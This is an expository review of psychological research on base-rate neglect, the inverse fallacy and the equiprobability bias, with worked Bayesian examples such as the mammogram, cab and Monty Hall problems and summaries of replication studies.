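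To estimate how much weight people put on the prior, Benjamin added problems with unequal priors and allowed for people's misuse of the evidence. The weight was 0.60 across 15 papers, but only 0.43 in the paid experiments. This makes it hard to attribute base-rate neglect to a lack of effort, though it doesn't prove that payment makes people worse, because different papers used different problems.

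When people underweight both the prior and the evidence, the two errors can partly offset each other. In a mammogram problem where the correct answer is 7.8%, a weight of 0.6 on the prior alone gives 35%, and adding a weight of 0.7 on the evidence lowers this to 22%. When the prior and the evidence favor the same hypothesis, the errors add up instead. Griffin and Tversky gave people a 90% prior for one of two hypotheses and then ten observations. Each observation had a 60% chance of favoring that hypothesis if it was true and a 40% chance if it was false.

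| Observations in favor | Correct posterior | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 of 10 | 98% | 85% |

The prior for the hypothesis was 90% and seven of the ten observations supported it, yet people's answers fell below 90%. Conservatism alone could not cause this, because someone who only underweights the evidence would still move up from 90%, though by too little, so people must also have underweighted the prior.

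### When evidence arrives one piece at a time

In many experiments people see one ball or bead at a time and report a new probability after each. The posterior after one bead is the prior for the next, so someone who underweights priors discounts all the earlier evidence again with each new bead. Benjamin calculates from eight papers on such tasks that people give an average weight of 0.88 to the prior and 0.53 to the new evidence.

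The effect of a 0.88 weight on the prior compounds over repeated updates. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, simulated a person with this weight on the prior and a weight of 0.51 on each bead, for two boxes with 60:40 and 40:60 color mixtures. Each new bead reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by 12%, so the first of eight beads counts only 41% as much as the last. As the log odds grow, so does the amount lost at each step, until it equals what a new bead adds. Even an endless run of blue beads would therefore never take the probability of the mostly blue box above 85%, although eight blue beads in a row should take it to 96%.

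Their experiments tested these predictions by showing people sequences of eight beads in mirror-image pairs. Both sequences in a pair had the same beads, but one had most of the majority color at the start and the other at the end. Order shouldn't matter, because the evidence is identical. In two online studies, the first with 151 people, recent beads had more influence than earlier ones, and beads that contradicted a person's current belief changed it more than beads that agreed with it. An underweighted prior would produce both patterns. People who neglected the prior more in the task also tended to hold more unusual beliefs outside it, but this correlation doesn't show that neglecting priors causes such beliefs.

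In 1977, Michael Troutman and James Shanteau found that people may become less confident in a prior without seeing any new evidence. After seeing two beads, their participants gave one box an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked them to update, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, people stayed at 50%, so they knew it contained no information.

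A constant weight on the prior doesn't explain why, in several experiments, the first pieces of evidence in a sequence had more influence than those in the middle. In some experiments, a third to a half of participants didn't change their answer after a new piece of evidence, so the average of 0.53 partly reflects people who ignored it.

### Priors that people do use

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had exaggerated base-rate neglect. In most of the experiments he examined, the base rate did affect people's answers, though how much varied with the task. He also questioned whether a stated base rate is always the right prior, since real situations often have several possible base rates, some unreliable. Levi replied in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), where he asked for a sharper distinction between problems that require people to use the base rate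 as their probability and problems that merely permit it.

Koehler was right about the first point. Even in the original experiment with engineers, the difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, so the prior had some effect. Benjamin accepts that people usually take base rates into account, but less than Bayes' theorem requires. The second point is a weaker defense of the participants in the cab problem and the doctors in Boston, who had only one base rate and no particular reason to distrust it.

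Outside such problems, people can have surprisingly good priors. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions from a single number, such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how much a film that has taken 40 million dollars so far will earn in total. They compared the answers with Bayesian predictions that used the actual distributions of life spans, film earnings and other quantities as priors.

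These problems have a standard answer for someone who knows nothing about the total T beforehand. Suppose the prior for T is proportional to 1/T, and we are equally likely to meet the man at any point in his life. The chance of meeting him at a particular age is also proportional to 1/T, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T² for all totals above his present age. Half of the posterior probability lies above twice that age, so someone with this prior would predict that an 18-year-old will die at 36 and a 90-year-old at 180.

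People expected an 18-year-old to live into his seventies and a very old man to live only a few more years. For films, whose earnings vary enormously, they raised their predictions roughly in proportion to what a film had already earned. The median answers were close to the Bayesian predictions for most of the quantities. People overestimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, but the pattern of their predictions was still about right.

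Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei objected in 2008 that a group's median can be accurate even if its members know little. They showed that people who each remember only a few relevant cases could produce similar medians. The experiment still shows that people don't start every problem from a uniform prior, but it doesn't establish that each person has a detailed prior for life spans or film earnings. People learned these priors from experience, whereas the cab problem gives them an unfamiliar percentage and asks them to combine it with another.

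### Is the neglect full or partial?

An average weight of 0.6 on the prior could mean that most people give it a bit more than half its proper weight, or that 60% of people use it fully and 40% ignore it. An average can also make a group look Bayesian when few of its members are.

The average answer can be close to the correct posterior even when most people's answers are not. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) reports data that Kopp collected in 1988 from 48 people, mostly students. Each person solved twelve problems with the same structure, about cabs or urns. The priors averaged 15% and the likelihoods 77.5%. When the evidence was a single ball from an urn, the average answer was 38.1%, close to the average correct posterior of 37.8%. But only 29% of participants were within 3 percentage points of the correct answer. Another 35% were that close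 to the prior and 25% to the likelihood, and these errors canceled out in the average. In the standard cab problem, with the numbers given as probabilities, 60% gave roughly the likelihood, 23% roughly the prior and only 2% roughly the posterior.

Kopp suggests that people have limited attention to divide between the prior and the evidence, so giving more weight to one leaves less for the other. In the simplest version of this model, the two weights add up to 1.

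Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, measured separately how much weight each person gave to the prior and to the evidence. A single estimate after one observation can't separate the two, because a low answer may come from a low weight on the evidence or a high weight on the prior. Participants therefore gave whole distributions. They saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and adjusted eleven bars to show how probable they thought it was that 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the chips were red. They then saw four red chips and one blue, and adjusted the bars again. Underweighting the prior shifts or reshapes the second distribution, while underweighting the evidence mainly lowers its peak.

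Their model describes neglect as a mixture of the stated prior and a uniform one:

effective prior = β × stated prior + (1 − β) × uniform prior

As with Grether's d, a β of 0 here means people ignore the prior and a β of 1 means they use it fully, but the values in between aren't comparable. In the mammogram problem, a β of 0.5 would turn the 1% prior into 25.5%, while a d of 0.5 would turn it into 9%.

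The researchers ran three experiments. In some conditions people drew their own prior before seeing any chips, and in others they were given one. The table shows the results after five chips. A β below 0.1 counts as near-total neglect, and a β above 0.9 counts as near-full use.

| Prior | Near-total neglect | In between | Near-full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, first experiment | 51% | 31% | 18% |
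| Their own, third experiment | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Given, second experiment | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Given, third experiment | 26% | 32% | 41% |

People used a prior more when they received it than when they had to invent it. This makes sense, since someone with no information about a bag may draw bars only because the experimenter asks for them, and then forget them once real chips appear. Ignoring such a prior is less of a mistake than ignoring a known disease rate. The given priors were also uncertain. In the second experiment, the prior came from a previous participant's remarks and drawing, so giving it less than full weight may have been reasonable.

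Howe and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how much weight a person gave the prior and how much they gave the evidence. If attention to one always came at the expense of the other, people who gave the prior less weight should have given the evidence more. This counts against the simplest version of Kopp's model as an explanation of how people differ from each other, although the same person could still trade one off against the other when moving between kinds of problems.

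Most of the classic problems combine a very low base rate with an accurate test, so people's answers to them are weak evidence of how they handle other numbers. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) varied the base rates, detection rates and false positive rates over a much wider range, and modeled each participant separately. Here too, one group of participants ignored the base rate almost entirely. Their answers fitted a model that adds up the numbers in the problem, each with its own weight, instead of multiplying them. The other group took almost full account of the base rate, and Bayes' theorem best described their answers.

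Group averages usually show partial neglect of the prior, with weights mostly between about 0.4 and 0.9. Among individuals, full neglect is common. It matches the answers of 36% of Bar-Hillel's participants, 45% of the doctors in 1978, and between about a quarter and three quarters of people in the experiments by Kopp and by Howe and colleagues, depending on the task. An average weight of 0.6 describes most individuals poorly, since many of them use the prior almost fully or hardly at all. But Howe and colleagues also found many people in between, so this division into two groups may not hold for every kind of problem.

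## Do people assume equal priors, or mistake the likelihood for the answer?

A person who answers 80% in the cab problem may be treating Blue and Green cabs as equally common, or may just be repeating the witness's 80% accuracy rate. Psychologists call the second error the inverse fallacy, which means giving P(D|H) when asked for P(H|D). *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (Franco, 2007) lists other names for it, including "conversion error" and "prosecutor's fallacy". Assuming equal priors and repeating the likelihood both leave out the base rate, but they are different calculations and usually give different answers.

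### When the answers coincide

Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by P(H)/P(D), so a likelihood above zero equals the posterior only when P(H) = P(D). For a medical test, let p be the base rate, a the probability of a positive result for a sick person and b the probability of one for a healthy person. The condition is then

p = ap + b(1 − p)

which we can rearrange as

(1 − a)p = b(1 − p)

The left side is the share of people who are sick but test negative, and the right side is the share who are healthy but test positive. The likelihood is therefore the correct answer only when missed cases and false positives are equally common. For the mammogram, this would require a base rate of about 32%. At the actual base rate of 1%, testing a thousand women results in 2 missed cancers and 95 false positives.

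The equal-prior answer is a/(a + b), which equals a only when the two likelihoods sum to 100%. It is higher than a if they sum to less, and lower if they sum to more. The table compares the answers for three well-known problems. The calculations for the disease question that doctors answered in Boston assume that the test detects every case.

| Problem | Correct posterior | Equal-prior answer | Likelihood | Common answer |
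|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 7.8% | 89% | 80% | 70–80% |
| Cabs | 41% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Boston disease question | 2% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The cab problem can't separate the two errors because both give an answer of 80%. The witness calls 80% of Blue cabs and 20% of Green cabs Blue, and since these likelihoods sum to 100%, assuming equal priors gives the same number as the likelihood. The same is true of any test that is equally accurate for both groups. If the witness instead recognized 80% of Blue cabs but only 60% of Green ones, assuming equal priors would give 67%, mistaking the likelihood for the answer would still give 80%, and the correct answer would be 26%.

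The common answer to the Boston question, 95%, matches the equal-prior answer, but the doctors could have reached it another way. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) notes that the original question doesn't say how often the test detects the disease, so the doctors had no such number to repeat. They were given the false positive rate of 5%, though, and could have subtracted it from 100% to get 95%. Assuming equal priors gives 1/1.05, or 95.2%, which also rounds to 95%.

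A doctor might do this subtraction after misreading "a false positive rate of 5%" as "5% of positive results are false". The doctor would be mistaking P(D|not H) for P(not H|D), which is the inverse fallacy applied to not H. The 95% answers are therefore weak evidence that the doctors assumed equal priors.

The mammogram problem is more useful because its likelihoods don't sum to 100%. Mandel (2014) points out in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* that ignoring the base rate completely would give 89%, while the doctors in Eddy's informal sample mostly said 70% to 80%. The likelihood of 80% fits their answers better. But the doctors could also have given the base rate a little weight. In Grether's equation, a weight of 0.16 on the prior gives 80%, and 0.28 gives 70%.

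### Making the priors equal

To study the inverse fallacy on its own, a 2002 study by Gaëlle Villejoubert and David Mandel gave 45 people problems in which the two hypotheses were equally common, so the equal-prior answer was correct and neglecting the base rate caused no error. The study also asked for the probabilities of both hypotheses, H and not H, whereas most experiments ask about only one.

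Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, describes a later experiment with numbers from the 2002 study. Participants imagined being on a game show where they met people from Group A or Group B, which were equally large. They learned whether each person had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common it was in each group. The problems used these likelihoods:

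| Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Sum of likelihoods | Correct probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2% | 44% | 95% and 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 80% | 75% and 25% |
| 80% | 40% | 120% | 67% and 33% |
| 98% | 58% | 156% | 63% and 37% |

Correct answers always sum to 100%. Someone who repeats the likelihoods gives answers that sum to anything from 44% to 156%. In Villejoubert and Mandel's experiment, people's answers summed to less than 100% when the likelihoods did, and to more than 100% when the likelihoods did.

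Conservatism alone can't explain this result. Giving the evidence too little weight moves both answers toward 50%, but they still sum to 100%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the inverse fallacy occurs even when there is no base rate to neglect. It can't show how much the fallacy contributes when the priors are unequal.

People weren't simply copying the likelihoods, either. That would have given an average sum of 100% across the four sets of numbers, but the actual average was about 92%.

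In Mandel's study, the answers of 43 trainee intelligence analysts in Canada only partly supported the explanation. Before any training, their answers summed to 83% on average when the likelihoods summed to less than 100%, and to 99% when the likelihoods summed to more. If the analysts had copied the likelihoods, the averages would have been 62% and 138%. Three analysts answered 50% for both groups in most of the problems. Of the other 40, just over half gave answers that summed to 100% every time. The two questions came one right after the other, which makes it easier to give answers that sum to 100%.

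### What people write down

Researchers can also look at people's calculations. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, including the mammogram and cab problems, and asked them to write down how they got their answers. They counted a calculation as identified only if it matched both the student's notes and final answer. The next table covers the 433 answers to problems that stated the base rate and both likelihoods as probabilities. The middle column shows the answer each calculation would give to the mammogram problem.

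| Calculation | Mammogram answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 7.8% | 69 |
| Likelihood, sometimes adjusted by up to 5 points | About 80% | 99 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.8% | 39 |
| Likelihood − false positive rate | 70.4% | 30 |
| Prior alone | 1% | 6 |
| Rarer calculations | Various | 71 |
| Not identified | Unknown | 119 |

The researchers don't list the equal-prior calculation, which divides one likelihood by the sum of both, among the methods students used. It could be one of the rarer calculations, each of which accounted for fewer than 1% of the study's 1,774 answers across all formats, or it could be among the answers they couldn't identify. Still, when students left out the prior, they most often used the likelihood alone.

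The table also suggests another explanation for the answers Eddy's doctors gave. They may have subtracted the false positive rate from the likelihood, which gives 70.4%, within the range of their usual answers. This method ignores the base rate but takes some account of how often healthy women test positive. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage warn that we can't infer base-rate neglect from an answer alone, because several calculations, including some that use the base rate, can produce similar numbers.

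The students may have had some sense of when the likelihood was a reasonable answer. They used it more often in problems where P(H)/P(D) was closer to 1, the value at which the likelihood equals the posterior. The correlation between how often they used it and the ratio's distance from 1 was −0.49 across the 15 problems, and −0.59 in a second study with 24 problems.

People's methods were also unstable in the second study. Fifteen students solved each problem in three mathematically equivalent versions that gave different probabilities. In 96% of cases, a student did not use the same identifiable method for all three versions. This is partly because one version didn't state the likelihood, so nobody could copy it. But one student's answers to the same question about German measles ranged from 0.1% to 95.7%. Many of these students probably had no firm view about the priors and were looking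 for some way to combine the numbers.

In the version that gave the base rate and both likelihoods, 37 of 360 answers came from subtracting the false positive rate from 100%. So some people do use the calculation that could explain the answer of 95% to the Boston question, but more answers (61) were the likelihood or close to it.

### Does one error cause the other?

Researchers disagree about how the two errors are related. Some think people answer with the likelihood because they undervalue base rates. Others think people first mistake the 80% for the answer and so see no reason to use the base rate.

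A training experiment supports the view that people neglect the base rate because they mistake the likelihood for the answer. In *Information-Seeking on Bayesian Conditional-Probability Problems*, Wolfe (1995) studied which numbers people look for when solving such problems. Many confused the test's detection rate with the answer, and they looked for the base rate less often than others did. Wolfe then taught some participants what the detection rate means, and they looked for the base rate more often and answered more accurately than an untrained group.

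If people just undervalued base rates, a lesson about the detection rate shouldn't help much. But learning that the detection rate isn't the answer may also have made people look for another number and notice the base rate. Mistaking the likelihood for the answer also can't fully explain the results of Kahneman and Tversky's engineers and lawyers study. Participants almost ignored the base rate when judging Jack, even though nobody had told them how often engineers fit his description.

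Franco tries to explain the inverse fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory, without suggesting that the brain is a quantum computer. In this model, a person's probability for A given B always equals their probability for B given A. The two likelihoods must then sum to 100%, so repeating the likelihood and assuming equal priors would always give the same answer, as in the cab problem. Franco accepts that the model doesn't fit problems that state likelihoods with a different sum, which are the problems that best demonstrate the fallacy.

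### Radiologists and a computer's diagnosis

In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested both explanations on 28 radiologists. CAD, or computer-aided detection, is software that looks for signs of disease in medical images. The radiologists learned the base rate of cancer, an imaginary CAD system's detection and false positive rates, and whether the system had reported cancer. They then estimated the probability of cancer without seeing any mammograms.

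The base rate was 0.5% or 5%, the detection rate was 95% or 100%, and the false positive rate took five values from 5% to 95%. The wide range of false positive rates helps to separate the errors. Suppose the base rate is 0.5% and the system detects every cancer. After a positive report, someone who repeats the likelihood answers 100% whatever the false positive rate is. Someone who assumes equal priors answers 95% when that rate is 5%, and 51% when it is 95%. The correct answers are 9% and 0.5%.

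The radiologists' answers were too high by 30 percentage points on average and varied a lot. Neither ignoring the base rate nor repeating the likelihood fully explained them. After a positive report, the answers depended on the false positive rate, which wouldn't happen if everyone were copying the likelihood. After a negative report, the radiologists largely ignored that rate. Some gave a substantial probability of cancer after a negative report from a system that never misses cancer, when the correct answer is zero.

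The evidence about the base rate is less clear. One analysis found that the base rate had no statistically significant effect on the radiologists' answers, but another found that neglecting it did not fully explain those answers. Each radiologist answered only 20 questions, and the study used only two base rates, both low, so it may have missed a small effect.

Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, extended the work to 23 people without professional training. Their four scenarios involved mammograms, breath tests for alcohol, and two versions of a drone searching for an enemy sniper. Together, the numbers in the problems explained about 30% to 45% of the variation in people's answers. No single factor accounted for more than 53% of the explained variation. Branch and Hegdé conclude that it is wrong to attribute such errors to any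 single cause.

This is a reasonable conclusion about the group, but the method could easily miss the inverse fallacy. In three of the four experiments, the detection rate was always the same. Someone who gave that rate as their answer after every positive report would always give the same answer, so the rate could not explain any of the variation between answers. A group could also include some people who copy the likelihood and others who combine the numbers, and then no single factor would explain the pooled results well.

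Both articles also print a formula for negative reports that divides by the probability of a positive report, so it can give a "probability" far above 1. This may be only a misprint, since Branch and colleagues correctly describe the case where the answer is zero.

### A likelihood with the wrong name

All these problems give the likelihood as a number. The researcher Abram Demski has a "pet theory" that also covers cases without numbers. Demski suggests that people have an intuitive sense of how well a hypothesis explains what they have observed, which corresponds roughly to its likelihood. Most people have no separate concept for this sense, so they call it a probability. On this view, base-rate neglect is the mistake of treating a likelihood as a probability.

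In one of Demski's examples, a person denies lying. A liar would be likely to do the same, but this doesn't make the person likely to be lying. The example also shows how mistaking the likelihood for the answer differs from assuming equal priors. If liars and honest people always deny lying, the likelihood of a denial from a liar is 100%, but equal priors give only a 50% probability that the person is lying. Someone who becomes convinced that the person is lying must be doing more than assuming equal priors.

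Demski applies the same idea to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read a description of a woman named Linda that suggested she was a feminist. Many rated "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

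Some invented numbers show how the likelihood could mislead people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bank tellers are feminists, and Linda's description fits 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The likelihood of the description is 10% for feminist bank tellers but only 1.9% for bank tellers in general. Yet of the 19 bank tellers who fit the description, only 10 are feminists.

*Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) formalizes this link by proving that people who ignore priors will commit the conjunction fallacy whenever the description has a higher likelihood under the combination than under the single option. But the Linda problem doesn't reveal which error people are making. Someone who directly compares the likelihoods, 10% and 1.9%, and someone who treats "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" as equally probable beforehand will both rank "feminist bank teller" higher.

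One reader objected that people often get this right without trying. A car alarm is very likely to sound during a theft, but few people who hear one conclude that there is a thief. The reader gave fire alarms as another example, and suspected that base-rate neglect involves more than confusing likelihood with probability.

The objection shows that people don't always make the mistake. Someone who has heard a hundred alarms and never seen a fire knows from experience that P(fire|alarm) is low, so they don't have to work it out from P(alarm|fire). Demski's theory could still be right about unfamiliar problems, where people know or can imagine how well a hypothesis explains the evidence but have no record of how often it turned out to be true.

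*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* offers a related explanation, arguing that people mistakenly judge how strong the evidence is when they are asked how probable the hypothesis is. The evidence can be strong even if the hypothesis is improbable, as with a positive mammogram.

If people judge the strength of the evidence, which depends on both likelihoods, their answers should be lower when the false positive rate is higher. If they report only how well the disease explains the result, that rate should not affect their answers. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's main table, 30 answers came from subtracting one likelihood from the other, a crude measure of the strength of evidence, and 99 came from using the likelihood almost unchanged. For written problems, Demski's version seems closer to what most people do, although neither explanation covers everyone.

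### Two frequencies to correct for

To get from a likelihood to a posterior, we have to multiply by P(H) and divide by P(D). Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can fail at either step. The model gives each frequency its own weight:

score = g × [log P(D|H) + w₁ log P(H) − w₂ log P(D)]

The score measures how strongly a person connects the data with the hypothesis, and g is a positive number that sets its scale. If both weights are 1, the score is based on the posterior. Other extreme values reproduce familiar mistakes:

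| Weight on P(H), w₁ | Weight on P(D), w₂ | Quantity behind the score | Mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | P(H\|D) | 7.8% |
| 0 | 0 | P(D\|H) | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | P(H and D) | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1 | P(H\|D)/P(H) | 7.8 times the prior |

The inverse fallacy amounts to correcting the likelihood for neither P(H) nor P(D). In 39 answers, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students multiplied the prior by the likelihood and stopped, which amounts to correcting for P(H) but not for P(D).

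The equal-prior answer isn't in the table, but it appears when a person compares the scores for cancer and no cancer. P(D) is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels, as in the odds form of Bayes' theorem. If the weight on P(H) is zero, only the likelihood ratio remains, which equals the posterior odds under equal priors.

Someone who repeats the likelihood and someone who assumes equal priors will therefore choose the same hypothesis if they can choose only between hypotheses. Shavit proves more generally that researchers cannot infer the weight people put on P(D) from such choices. To measure that weight, researchers have to ask for numerical ratings or have people choose between two pieces of evidence that differ in how common they are.

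Some evidence that people undercorrect for P(D) comes from experiments where they learn from a series of cases. For example, two symptoms might each indicate a disease 75% of the time, but one occurs in 24 patients, 18 of whom have the disease, and the other occurs in 8 patients, 6 of whom have it. People in such experiments tend to judge the more common symptom the stronger sign. Shavit describes a 2011 experiment by Miguel Vadillo and colleagues in which the outcome followed a common cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time. People still gave higher predictions for the common cue.

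This fits a low weight on P(D), but it could also happen because people pay most attention to cases where the cue and the outcome occur together. In 2007, Masasi Hattori and Mike Oaksford published another model of such learning, which outperformed 40 other models of how people judge whether two things go together. It is equivalent to setting both of Shavit's weights to one half. For the mammogram it would give about 25%, between the posterior and the likelihood. But people who learn from cases may reason differently from people who read percentages, so we can't assume the same weights apply to both.

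The two weights are hard to measure separately because P(D) partly depends on P(H). For example, raising the base rate of cancer from 1% to 10% also raises the share of positive mammograms from 10.3% to 16.6%. Shavit shows that an analysis that leaves out P(D) can make a perfectly accurate person appear to severely neglect the prior.

The model's central prediction is that explaining people's answers requires two different weights, which experimenters can estimate separately, rather than one general tendency to ignore how common things are. Shavit describes a rating experiment that could test this, but says nobody has run it yet. If a single weight fit people's ratings equally well, there would be little reason to treat neglect of P(D) as a separate error.

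## Why are people drawn to equal probabilities?

A person who ignores the prior answers as if the hypotheses had started equally probable. People can also arrive at equal probabilities without changing the prior, either by dividing the posterior equally between the remaining possibilities or by reporting a number near 50% when they are unsure.

In the mammogram problem, these habits lead to different answers. Equal priors for cancer and no cancer give a posterior of 89% after a positive result. Someone who reasons that the woman either has cancer or doesn't, so both must now be equally probable, makes the posterior uniform and answers 50%. Someone who calculates the correct 7.8% but doesn't trust the calculation might move a quarter of the way toward 50% and report 18%.

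### The Monty Hall problem

The best-known case of a uniform posterior is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it, choosing at random if there are two such doors. He opens door 3 and offers to let you switch to door 2.

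Most people think it makes no difference whether they switch, according to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions* (2021). Bayes' theorem gives a different answer:

| Car behind | Prior | Likelihood of the host opening door 3 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door 2 or door 3. If it is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. He was therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so switching doubles your chance of winning.

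People who answer 1/2 use the likelihoods only to rule out door 3. They ignore the difference between the other two likelihoods, 1/2 and 1. This error isn't base-rate neglect, because the priors are equal. Someone who ignored the priors and divided the likelihood for door 2 by the sum of the likelihoods would get the correct answer, 1/(1/2 + 1 + 0) = 2/3.

The answer 1/2 would be right if the host didn't know where the car was, opened door 2 or 3 at random, and happened to reveal a goat behind door 3. The likelihood of this is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the posteriors are equal. Some people who answer 1/2 may have this host in mind. *Rationality, the Bayesian standpoint, and the Monty-Hall problem* (2015) argues more generally that psychologists have been wrong to call people's answers non-Bayesian. But the standard wording says that the host knows where the car is,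 so a person who imagines that he doesn't has missed the fact that makes switching worthwhile.

*Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (2015) describes a simpler explanation, in which seeing two closed doors creates the illusion that each has a 50% chance. In 2004, Craig Fox and Jonathan Levav proposed a general account of such answers, which they called "partition-edit-count", in which people list the possibilities, cross out any that the new information rules out, and count the rest. With the doors, people list three, cross out one, and give each of the other two a probability of 1/2.

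Counting the remaining possibilities gives the right answer if they have equal priors and equal likelihoods. It fails in the Monty Hall problem because the likelihoods differ, and in another well-known puzzle because the priors differ. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How probable is it that both are boys? The answer is 1/3, but many people say 1/2, because the children must be either two boys or a boy and a girl. Before we know anything about the children, the probability of a boy and a girl is 1/2 and the probability of two boys is only 1/4. Both kinds of family are certain to have at least one boy, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior for two boys is still half the posterior for a boy and a girl.

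The answer of 1/2 therefore comes from unequal likelihoods treated as equal in one puzzle, and from unequal priors treated as equal in the other. (The second puzzle also depends on how we learn about the boy. If we meet one of Mr. Smith's children at random and it is a boy, the likelihood is 1 for two boys and 1/2 for a boy and a girl. This exactly offsets the difference in the priors, and 1/2 is correct.)

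### Dice, cards and raffles

The "equiprobability bias" is the tendency to treat the outcomes of any random process as equally probable. Marie-Paule Lecoutre described it in 1992, and Gauvrit and Morsanyi (2014) review the research in *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective*. In a classic example with two dice, a total of 11 is twice as probable as a total of 12 (2/36 versus 1/36), because 11 can be a 5 and then a 6 or a 6 and then a 5, while 12 requires two sixes. But people strongly tend to think the two totals are equally probable.

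In 2008 Ruma Falk and Avital Lann used people's attraction to uniformity to explain errors in a puzzle about three cards. One card is red on both sides, one is green on both sides, and one has a side of each color. Someone draws a card at random and puts it on a table, and the side facing up is red. People typically say the probability that the other side is also red is 1/2, because two cards have a red side, but it is 2/3. The likelihood of seeing red is 1 for the all-red card, 1/2 for the mixed card and 0 for the green card, so the calculation is the same as for the Monty Hall problem.

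The error also occurs in much easier problems. In one, a teacher draws a name from a hat to choose a winner from a class of nine boys and six girls. Some university students said that a boy and a girl were equally likely to win, although the probability of a boy is 9/15, or 60%. They may have thought that the numbers of boys and girls didn't matter because the draw was fair and the winner had to be one or the other.

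Gauvrit and Morsanyi argue that people are right to associate randomness with equal probabilities but apply the idea to the wrong outcomes. Several other researchers have concluded that the association itself is a misunderstanding of randomness. Gauvrit and Morsanyi point out that a fair die, a shuffled deck and a raffle do make the basic outcomes equally probable, and that some mathematical theories of randomness require uniformity. If a hat holds the names of nine boys and six girls, each name is equally likely to be drawn, so drawing a boy's name is more likely than drawing a girl's. Similarly, when two dice are rolled, each ordered pair has the same chance, but two pairs add up to 11 and only one adds up to 12.

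This is a good explanation of the dice and the raffle, and it could also explain why the bias seems to increase with education in probability. The first definition students learn is usually Laplace's, the number of favorable cases divided by the number of all cases, and they practice it on coins, dice and cards. The definition works only if the cases are equally probable, which is easy to forget when every textbook example meets that condition. Students who forget it can choose the wrong cases to count, as d'Alembert did with two coin tosses.

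Gauvrit and Morsanyi also include a problem about two hospitals, one with 10 births a day and the other with 50. Which hospital will have more days when over 60% of the babies are boys? Many people say such days are equally likely at both, but the probability is about 17% at the small hospital and 6% at the large one. This seems to be a different mistake, because the two events aren't alternatives whose probabilities add up to 100%. People who call them equally likely have probably just ignored the number of births. It can also be natural to say "equally likely" when one sees no relevant difference.

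### How a question suggests a prior

The raffle has an obvious correct list of cases, the names in the hat. Many questions don't, so their wording can influence which cases people list. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people to estimate the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next ...". This suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, with a prior of 1/2 each. They asked others to estimate the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven possibilities with a prior of 1/7 each.

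Both questions ask about the same event, but people's answers moved toward the equal share that the wording suggested. Across this question and two similar ones in the study, people gave the share from the longer list, such as 1/7, 49% of the time when the wording suggested that list and 19% of the time when it suggested two possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich also checked whether wording that suggests the longer list simply lowers people's answers. They asked how likely it was that the hottest day would be a weekday, for which counting days gives 5/7. The wording that suggested seven possibilities raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

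These were small studies, with between 42 and 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. The table shows the median answers:

| Event | Equal share of two, or from the longer list | Median, two-way wording | Median, list wording |
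|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% or 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% or 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 60% | 71% |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 70% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the expected direction, but the difference for IBM was not statistically significant, and the difference for the lacrosse league was significant in only one of two tests. The effects were mostly weaker than in 2003. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies replicated by their criteria, although they had to decide afterwards how to count a study with three questions. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the entry for the original study in an online atlas of replications, records the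 outcome as "mixed".

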